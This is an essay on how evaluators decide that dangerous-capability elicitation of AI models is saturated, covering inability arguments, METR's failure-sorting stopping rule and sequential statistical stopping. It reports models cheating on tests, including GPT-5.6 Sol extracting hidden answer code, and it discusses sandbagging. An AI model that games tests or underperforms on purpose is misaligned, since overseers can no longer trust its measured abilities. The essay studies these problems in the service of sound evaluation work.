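# Deciding when dangerous-capability elicitation has gone far enough, and what safety margin to add

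## What it means to say that elicitation is saturated

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluators who run these tests give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and record how many it completes. Elicitation is the effort to get the model's best performance on these tasks, rather than its first or usual one. Evaluators can reword the instructions, supply tools, allow more computation, or train the model further on examples of the task. They can always try something else, so someone has to decide when to stop.

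Deciding whether elicitation has gone far enough is hardest when the model fails. Suppose a model is tested on a piece of server software and misses a flaw that a skilled attacker would find. It may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it too little help, in which case a more patient attacker with better tools would succeed with the same model. The failed attempt can look much the same either way. A developer who wants to rely on the failure has to show that more help would not have changed the result. One way is to argue that elicitation is saturated, which means roughly that the evaluators kept trying harder and the model's results stopped improving.

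### How far help can move a score

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques: prompting the model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. The list also includes the scaffold, a program around the model that feeds it the results of its actions and lets it try again. According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples.

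*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. In the benchmark's first results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. A project called Naptime then built a new scaffold, and with it the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

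The problem also affects models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a recent frontier model's time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes 80% of the time. The horizon was about 40 minutes when the model could use 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that it reads and writes) per task, and about four hours when it could use 50 million.

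The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that a stated actor could reach with the same model. In the first GPT-4 Turbo result, the gap was 66 points on a single attempt for someone with Naptime's scaffold, but it may have been zero for someone typing questions into a chat window. The gap is therefore undefined until the actor is named, and a score alone is weak evidence of what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI models, goes further and argues that a capability claim that doesn't state how the model was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration.

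Every score depends on the help the model is given, so evaluators need to decide what level of performance to measure. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, proposes in its elicitation guidelines to measure what people could probably reach with plausible amounts of further enhancement. It gives three reasons. People may fine-tune a model if its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are published or stolen. Even without the weights, a large public will try many prompts and tools that no test team thought of. Finally, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has altered the model to fail these particular tests while leaving the underlying ability in place, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

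### The argument that rests on the failure

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the industry body's large member developers, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model falls short of the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument: the model is safe to release or keep because it cannot perform the dangerous task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that the model must be unable to perform the task even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. Refusals and usage filters therefore do not count towards inability.

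*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument, which comes to this in slightly simplified terms:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified how users or AI systems could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted model.
2. A model that cannot do certain proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning for them.
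4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at them.
5. The model will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough, compared with the users and the AI systems, at finding harmful strategies.

The failure is the only part of this that evaluators observe. A claim that elicitation is saturated supports the premise that fine-tuning, or whatever else they tried, brought out the model's ability. It is no evidence that the tasks resemble a real attack, and at best weak evidence that the model will still fail a year later.

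*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the argument in more detail for cyberattacks. It starts from the danger that a person without technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to recover a hidden string of characters. To set the passing score, the developer needs to know how well people at different skill levels do on the same exercises without the model. The model passes the safety test if it cannot raise the untrained person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

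The template requires a separate claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit, and how much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. A danger that involves unskilled attackers may call for only limited elicitation, while one that involves skilled attackers calls for much more. The template also distinguishes too little effort by the evaluators from sandbagging, where the model scores below its real ability in a test because it has learned or chosen to. The distinction matters for saturation because a sandbagging model's score could stay flat however many tokens the evaluators allow.

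### The inference in one line

The whole inference fits in one inequality, with every term in points on the same test:

S + A + M < T

S is the measured score. A is how much the named attacker could add to that score today, using methods or resources that the evaluators did not use. M is a safety margin for errors in S and A and for later gains. T is the capability threshold, expressed as a score. If S + A + M is below T, the inability argument holds as far as elicitation is concerned.

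METR's example protocol (2024) has the same structure. The developer runs the model on the tasks, combines the results into one score, adjusts that score for further elicitation or scaling, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Splitting the adjustment into A and M is useful because they rest on different evidence. A concerns what a particular attacker has now, while much of M concerns methods that nobody has invented yet. The record here is not reassuring. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of how well elicitation techniques work, notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. METR's work on post-training enhancements (2024) attributes later gains to the developer's own improvements before the next round of tests and to malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

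Some writers build the margin into the threshold instead. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds conservatively enough that an improvement after release does not necessarily make the model dangerous. Lowering the threshold T by ten points has the same arithmetical effect as raising the margin M by ten. But it increases the risk that nobody adds a margin, since the people who set the threshold and the people who run the tests may each assume that the other group has done so.

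To show that A is small, a developer might use its red team as a substitute for the attacker, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result is an upper bound on theirs. In the post's example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are individually more skilled. But no red team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, which is roughly what a developer faces years after publishing a model's weights. The post recommends bounding what attackers can do under present conditions and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own secured servers.

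Saturation can also justify a small A. If more effort of every kind open to the attacker would add almost nothing, it hardly matters that the attacker might spend more effort than the evaluators did. But that condition is demanding, and most claims of saturation cover only one kind of effort.

These estimates must be more precise the closer a model is to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in quick benchmark comparisons, even a significant measurement error would not bring a model near the level of concern if it is far below it. Rough estimates of A and M are enough for a model that scores 3% against a threshold of 60%, although the GPT-4 Turbo case shows that a score of 5% does not by itself mean a model is far from the threshold.

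### Two things that both go by the name of saturation

Elicitation is saturated when further effort of a stated kind would raise the score by no more than a stated small amount. Anyone who claims saturation should therefore specify the kind of effort (such as tokens or training examples), the amount of it, and how large an increase counts as small.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, even under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. More elicitation could not have raised those scores by much because they were already near the maximum. The plateau therefore reflects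 the difficulty of the tasks and is not evidence that the models had reached their limit.

The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the score stops rising. In McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues' *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an AISI study of how scores change with the computation a model may use, two models levelled off on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tried on it, seems to have run out of ability at a low level. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing a high share of the steps, but not all. For an inability argument, the score at which a model levels off matters as much as the fact that it does.

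Elicitation can also look saturated when the test is too hard for the budget. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who compared budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million tokens and counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero each time. Those results would not have shown whether a larger budget would help.

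Performance can level off with one kind of effort and still improve with another. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added about 0.3 points. But letting the models submit more than one answer raised the share of attempts that reached a fixed mark by about 14 points, with nearly all of the gain coming within three submissions. An evaluator who allowed only one answer would have missed that gain, however large the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues attribute weak gains to their own protocol and say that other scaffolds or tools might do better.

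### Why a success proves more than a failure

A successful attempt shows that a model can do a task once evaluators have checked that it did not memorise a published solution, exploit a fault in the scoring or make a lucky guess. To guard against lucky guesses, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two separate attempts. After these checks, no later experiment will show that the ability was absent.

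A model's failures limit our estimate of its ability only under the methods tried. Evaluators report the highest score the model reached with any method they tried, but an attacker could achieve the highest score among all the methods open to them. Chance variation aside, trying another method can only raise the reported score or leave it unchanged, so a further failure can't show that an earlier score was too high. It also can't rule out that a method the evaluators overlooked would have done better.

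Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue from this that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is close to its best. Redwood Research, by contrast, defines elicitation as a procedure that yields an upper bound, and considers how well it works a messy empirical question.

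Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what is being bounded. Nobody knows how to bound everything a model could do under every possible method. An argument about misuse only needs a bound on what certain people can get the model to do, and Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators could in principle provide one by being better at elicitation than the attackers. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, in which case A could fall below zero. But Barnett and Thiergart deny that present evaluations meet this standard. They doubt that evaluators can match a determined state, and they point out that evaluators lose their advantages if someone steals the weights. They also think the comparison fails for a misaligned AI system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had elicited.

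That seems right for states and for published weights. It is less convincing for amateurs, because a serious test team can plausibly have more resources than they do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every evaluation result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative safety margin above it. The advice is sound, but a margin protects only if it is at least as large as what the evaluators missed, which was 66 points in the first test of GPT-4 Turbo.

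### An invented example

The following case is invented. No real company, model or test suite stands behind the figures.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 cyber tasks, and the developer's framework sets the capability threshold at a score of 60%. The model's average score over repeated attempts at each task is 39.5% with a budget of 5 million tokens per task and 41% with 10 million. The developer wants to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability and that elicitation is saturated.

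Doubling the tokens raised the score by 1.5 points. Whether elicitation is saturated with respect to tokens over this range depends on the limit the developer set beforehand for a small gain. It is saturated if the limit was 2 points per doubling, but not if it was 1. A small gain at the last doubling doesn't mean the next will be smaller. AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to success rates on its own cyber tasks. The two scores also don't show what fine-tuning or a better scaffold would do, because the developer has so far varied only the tokens.

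In the inequality, S is 41 and T is 60. That leaves the developer 19 points to cover both A (whatever the attacker could add today) and M (the margin for error and later gains).

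## Stopping when the remaining failures have no easy fix

The developer in the invented example knows how many tasks the model failed, but not why. A model that refuses to start a task or garbles a command may well be able to do the task, but one that works at it for hours and misunderstands the cryptography probably can't. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are based on this difference, and they contain probably the most explicit stopping rule published. In outline, evaluators read the failed attempts, fix what is easy to fix, and stop when the remaining failures have no obvious fix. They therefore don't have to carry out every enhancement that METR wants the score to reflect.

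### Preparing the model and sorting its failures

The procedure starts with basic elicitation. Evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They also give it their best scaffold, which must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use whichever scores highest. METR also says the model should be no worse than earlier generations at basics such as using its tools in the right format.

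The evaluators then read the failed attempts and sort the failures into three classes. The first is spurious failures, which have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal that a little fine-tuning would probably remove, and a model that submits its answer without checking it, even though it has plenty of its token budget left.

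A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more effort would help. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the task.

METR calls the third class of failures "tradeoffs": an easy fix for one task may hurt performance on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes a task. Telling it to check less would help on that task but hurt on tasks where careful checking improves results.

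Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. When a failure comes from the model's habits, METR looks for three signs that it is spurious. First, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. Second, GPT-4 could learn to recognise examples of it with high accuracy. Third, it recurs, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard tasks are.

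### The loop and its exit

Evaluators do their experimenting on a development set of tasks and keep a separate test set for the final score. On the development set they repeat a cycle. They find the most important causes of failure, fix or patch the spurious ones, and try to remove the others by training the model or improving the scaffold. They may leave the cycle once they have dealt with every spurious failure and one of two further conditions holds:

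- they have addressed all the major types of failure, or
- they have addressed the top five, and new types keep emerging as the old ones disappear.

"Addressed" means less than "fixed". For a real failure, a good-faith attempt is enough.

When a failure on the test set is spurious, evaluators can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. METR lets evaluators either treat tradeoffs as spurious at test time or repair them on the development set and accept any that come back. Treating them as spurious seems better for an inability argument about misuse, because an attacker with a single target only needs a repair that works on that target.

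The separate test set guards against overfitting, where evaluators fit their prompts and tools so closely to the development tasks that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign. An outside reviewer can read the test transcripts and check that every remaining failure has an explanation and a permitted label. But the rule allows a real failure to remain without any attempt to fix it if it never appeared on the development set, so a small or unrepresentative development set makes the rule easier to satisfy.

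According to METR's *Resources*, the index page of its evaluation guide, a small team experienced in such work can hopefully achieve this level of elicitation within a month. Detecting and correcting failures at test time may still take a lot of labour.

### A refusal, a formatting error and a reasoning error

The invented developer's model scored 41 against a threshold of 60. Suppose that the 100 tasks are the test set, and that the model lost 12 points by refusing, 9 by writing commands in a format that the scaffold could not read, and 38 by reasoning wrongly about how the target software manages memory. By METR's criteria, the refusals and formatting errors are spurious and the reasoning errors are real. Suppose also that when the evaluators remove the spurious faults and rerun those tasks, the model recovers a third of the 21 points it lost on them.

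| Treatment | Gained from refusals | Gained from formatting errors | Gained from reasoning errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every failure as it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Fix the spurious failures and rerun | 4 | 3 | 0 | 48 |
| Count the spurious failures as successes | 12 | 9 | 0 | 62 |

METR permits both of the last two treatments, but the model scores 12 points below the threshold under one and 2 points above it under the other. Counting the runs as successes takes less work and is more cautious, because a model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. A sensible developer would try that first and rerun the tasks only if the result came out too high.

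In the inequality S + A + M < T, a rerun moves points from A to S. If the developer had included 7 points in A because an attacker could remove the refusals and formatting errors, it should now subtract those points from A.

METR's 2024 trial of the scheme on OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that the choice of treatment matters. METR labelled 78 of 152 failed runs spurious (51%), 68 real (45%) and 6 tradeoffs (4%). It then took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. Staff rewound each run to the mistake, sampled several next actions and continued from the first one without the mistake, repeating this whenever the mistake came back.

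Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Counting all ten as successes would have credited the model with six runs it failed even with help. The ten runs came from tasks on which METR already expected many spurious failures, so the 40% success rate doesn't apply to spurious failures in general.

### How much depends on the evaluators' judgement

Meeting METR's exit condition is not enough to show that elicitation is saturated, because the condition does not depend on the score. Evaluators could meet it while each round of repairs was still adding several points, and its second branch lets them stop while new types of failure are still appearing. A new type appeared in the GPT-4o experiment, where half of the runs that failed after the correction did so because the model began repeating the same action until its tokens ran out.

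Without some limit of this kind, METR's cycle might never end, and the GPT-4o figures give the limit of five some support. The five most common of the 17 types of mistake made up about 74% of the total. The other twelve averaged about 2% each, so repairing one more would usually change little. But the two largest types were bad reasoning (28%) and bad plans (16%), and evaluators can address those without making them any rarer. A better rule would also require that the score has levelled off, for example that the last two rounds of repairs together raised it by less than 2 points.

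The labels are also open to dispute. METR lists giving up with plenty of token budget left as spurious, and giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff. Two people reading the same transcript could reasonably disagree about which label applies. In the invented example, suppose a second reader decides that 15 of the 38 points lost to reasoning errors were cases of giving up early, which is spurious. The score then rises from 48 to 53 if reruns again recover a third, or from 62 to 77 if the developer counts those runs as successes.

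Whether a failure counts as "real" depends on the evaluators' imagination as well as on the model. METR counts failures caused by inadequate scaffolding as real if better tools would take a lot of work to build or even identify. Before Naptime, an evaluator could reasonably have called GPT-4 Turbo's failures on buffer overflows real. Redwood Research says models might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people. Evaluators who ask what a competent person would have done differently are unlikely to think of such strategies.

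A developer who wants a low score also has a reason to label failures "real". METR's safeguard against one kind of manipulation is that excluding or rerunning runs should not lower the total score. This check won't catch a failure wrongly labeled "real", because the label leaves the score unchanged, but an outside reader of the transcripts might. METR also suggests testing the procedure itself on a reference model such as GPT-4, or on a model trained to hide its ability.

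When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the three classes behave differently. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

AISI's elicitation checklist covers experimental discipline more than when to stop. It tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. They also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat them. The instruction to exhaust prompting techniques is the closest to a stopping rule, but AISI's summary of the checklist doesn't explain how researchers can tell when they have done so. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

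Some of AISI's practice has since spread to other countries. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, refers to AISI's protocol for splitting the tasks three ways. Evaluators explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70–80% of the total and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES describes tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That log would let a reader check whether the last few changes were still raising the score, which METR's exit condition does not.

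### When the treatment of cheating settles the result

Evaluators have to classify successes as well as failures. A model can pass a task by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. METR calls this cheating and normally counts such runs as failures.

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks and confirmed 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 2 hours 45 minutes if those runs counted as failures and about 3 hours 50 minutes if they counted as successes. METR also found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model lacked. Dropping those tasks while still counting cheating as failure raised the lower estimate to about 3 hours 30 minutes. Dropping them and counting cheating as success gave 5 hours 15 minutes. None of these changes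 affected METR's verdict, because it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

By June 2026 the choice mattered a great deal. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

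| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

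A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes that it could, so the top and bottom rows serve as rough bounds. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions but loses much of the evidence. It left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

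The 2024 guidelines also let evaluators alter and rerun a task when a clear bug makes it differ from its specification. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes, rewording the instructions and rerunning the tasks would replace a dispute over labels with a measurement, but it would be expensive, and the model might find new loopholes.

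METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own attempt to elicit the model's capabilities provides almost no support for it.

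The problem extends beyond METR's software tasks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting cheating as failure is especially hard to defend in cyber evaluations, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill the evaluators want to measure.

### Whether another team could do better

METR's 2024 procedure ends with the evaluators stating that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so another team would be unlikely to do significantly better on the test set. They also state that they believe any safety margin they used is sufficient.

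The first declaration only requires evaluators to vouch that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain within a week. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring such a gain. The public may try far more than 100 strategies on a widely used model, so a developer that relies on the declaration has to cover those lucky discoveries in A or M.

METR has sometimes been unable to offer even this much. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. METR had relatively little time to test o3, a later OpenAI model, and used only simple scaffolds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected more elicitation could produce higher scores. An evaluator who runs out of time before meeting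 a stopping rule should say so, as METR did.

In later reports, METR argues more directly that no large gap remains. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse than METR's, with an estimated time horizon below an hour on a slightly different set of tasks. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. That assurance is valuable because OpenAI has more experience with its model than any outsider. But METR didn't verify it, and OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result.

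The comparison of scaffolds has been controversial. A critical essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR's set-up is almost certainly worse than Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The suspicion is reasonable, because Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in results from a public leaderboard of AI agents that, in some cases, the choice of scaffold matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

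METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests the suspicion on two models. METR ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Codex and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose scaffolds. To allow for chance, it recalculated the time horizons many times on resampled data. Claude Code beat METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

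This is good evidence that two obvious alternatives would not have produced a dramatic gain for these models on these tasks. A contest with another team would have given stronger evidence. METR's own staff adapted the two products, which people mostly use interactively, and METR thought minor changes, such as prompts not to give up early, could make them perform moderately better. A rival team would have made those changes and looked for others.

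METR's guidelines recommend checking the declarations in hindsight, by having another team try to improve the score and by comparing later performance with the projection. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report allows a rough version of the second check. In November 2025, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol two months after that date, on a newer version of the task suite, and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures. That fits the projection, but the estimates of 71 and 270 hours, which classify those runs differently, would not, so even the hindsight check here depends on how evaluators classify the runs.

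Experience after release can also provide evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, carried very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of reports is useful evidence when success would be easy to notice, but it is much weaker evidence for cyberattacks or weapons, where anyone who found a better way to use the model would have good reason to keep quiet.

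## How many runs are enough for a verdict below the threshold

A language model picks its words partly at random, so with the same prompt and tools it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR has seen large differences between runs even with the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero. A measured score is therefore an estimate of the model's average over many runs. After choosing an elicitation method, evaluators still have to decide how many runs to make.

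More runs reduce only random error. A thousand extra runs of GPT-4 Turbo with its original setup would presumably have given a more precise figure near 5%, but would not have shown how much Naptime's scaffold could add.

### METR's rule

METR's example protocol has a rule for developers whose argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold. The developer runs each task once and calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed to contain the true score in 95 out of 100 such evaluations. If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the developer can stop. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer can either rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below it, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that can't or won't keep running the tasks therefore has to accept the stricter safeguards, which seems right,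 since the developer is the one claiming that the model is below the threshold.

METR argues that raising confidence from 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of error, to 99% would add little, because most of the doubt is about whether the threshold is in the right place. If a model scores below the threshold by chance, its true ability is also probably only just above it. For abilities with a high chance of causing catastrophe, METR accepts that much higher confidence may be appropriate.

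The developer in the invented example scored 41% on 100 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100), or 4.9 points, and the 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, from 31 to 51. The model passes METR's rule against a threshold of 60, but sampling error takes up about 10 of the 19 points the developer had for A and M. With the score of 48 from the reruns, the interval runs from 38 to 58, which leaves only 2 points for A and M.

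Repeating the tasks removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits a score's variance into the spread in difficulty between tasks and the randomness of the answers to each task. Running every task K times divides the second part by K but doesn't change the first. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and six runs cut it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so an interval of plus or minus 10 points would shrink to about plus or minus 6 at best. If the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, repetition doesn't narrow the interval at all.

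Whether this floor matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs can make the interval for the fixed set as narrow as the developer likes, but the interval for the wider population stays wider because a different sample of questions could have given a different score.

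An inability argument uses proxy tasks to draw a conclusion about attacks outside the suite, so it needs at least the second kind of accuracy. Running all the tasks again, as METR instructs, may then never bring the interval below the threshold, in which case the developer would have to write new tasks.

### Why repeated checks need a correction

Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the threshold. Its measured score will drift above and below that value as runs accumulate. If a developer checks after every batch and stops the first time the interval falls below the threshold, only an unlucky streak for the model can end the testing. Each extra check is therefore another chance to stop during such a streak and wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold.

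Clinical trials have the same problem. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would show a statistically significant difference if the accumulating data were repeatedly tested at the 5% level. The chance was 5% with one test, 8% with two, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and it approached certainty as the number of tests grew. These figures count errors in both directions. A developer is only at risk of wrongly placing a model below the threshold, so its error rate would be about half as large for a few checks, but would keep growing in the same way.

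Pocock's correction requires stronger evidence at every check. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each test has to be significant at the 1.58% level if there are five tests, or at the 1.06% level if there are ten, and the organisers have to fix the number of tests in advance. Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five checks of the data. At the last check, the difference in tumour response was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1.58% level, and he called it interesting but inconclusive.

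The same correction can reverse the verdict in the invented example. Suppose the developer ran its 100 tasks in five batches of 20 and checked after each batch whether it could stop. If the model's final score were 48, the ordinary interval would end at 58 and the model would pass. With Pocock's correction for five checks, the interval would run from 36 to just over 60, so the developer would have to collect more data or treat the model as above the threshold.

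Evaluators who don't want to fix the number of checks in advance can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with an error guarantee that covers all of them at once. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmarks. Whenever and for whatever reason the evaluator stops, the chance that the current interval misses the true score is at most the stated error rate. This guarantee makes the interval wider at any given number of runs.

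*CELEUS* (2026) offers a similar guarantee and divides the permitted error between the estimate for the available pool of questions and the step from that pool to the wider population. A guarantee that extends to the wider population suits an inability argument better than one about the pool alone.

### AISI's tool for stopping early

Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, so unnecessary runs are expensive. AISI's open-source program, optstop, checks the results as they come in and stops sampling once the estimate is good enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works.

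For tasks scored pass or fail, optstop fits a hierarchical Bayesian model. Each task i has its own success rate θᵢ, and the model links the rates like this:

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

Here μ is the typical level of success across the group of tasks, σ is how much the tasks differ, and zᵢ is the position of task i within that spread. The program starts with weak assumptions about μ and σ and updates them as results arrive. Because the tasks share μ and σ, the program pulls each task's estimate towards the group's average, so a task whose only run failed still gets an estimate above zero. The pull weakens as the task accumulates runs.

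From this model optstop calculates a credible interval for the average success rate, which is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold. It can then stop in two ways:

- *Precision:* the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose beforehand. In Pilditch's main test this was 5 points, at 97% probability.
- *Stabilisation:* the interval has almost stopped narrowing. The program fits a line to the recent widths and stops when its slope is close to zero.

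If neither condition is met, the evaluation runs to its full planned budget. Stabilisation concerns the width of the interval under one method and doesn't indicate whether a larger token budget would raise the score.

Testing can stop too early if a model succeeds very rarely, because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval near zero before the first success appears. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points is effectively a target of 1. It also makes the stabilisation condition five times stricter.

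Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings that combined three types of scoring with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten runs of each. He let every run finish, noted where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the full score. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs across all settings, and 59% to 84% with pass-or-fail scoring. The early score differed from the full one by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved about 5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, needed 318 of 2,000 runs. GPT-4o, which got about half of a set of science questions right, needed 815 of 1,980, since pass-or-fail results are noisiest near 50%.

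These savings are large, but they come from public question sets with many cheap runs. Pilditch expects smaller savings where the design is already lean, and a team that can afford only ten attempts at a simulated network attack has few runs to cut.

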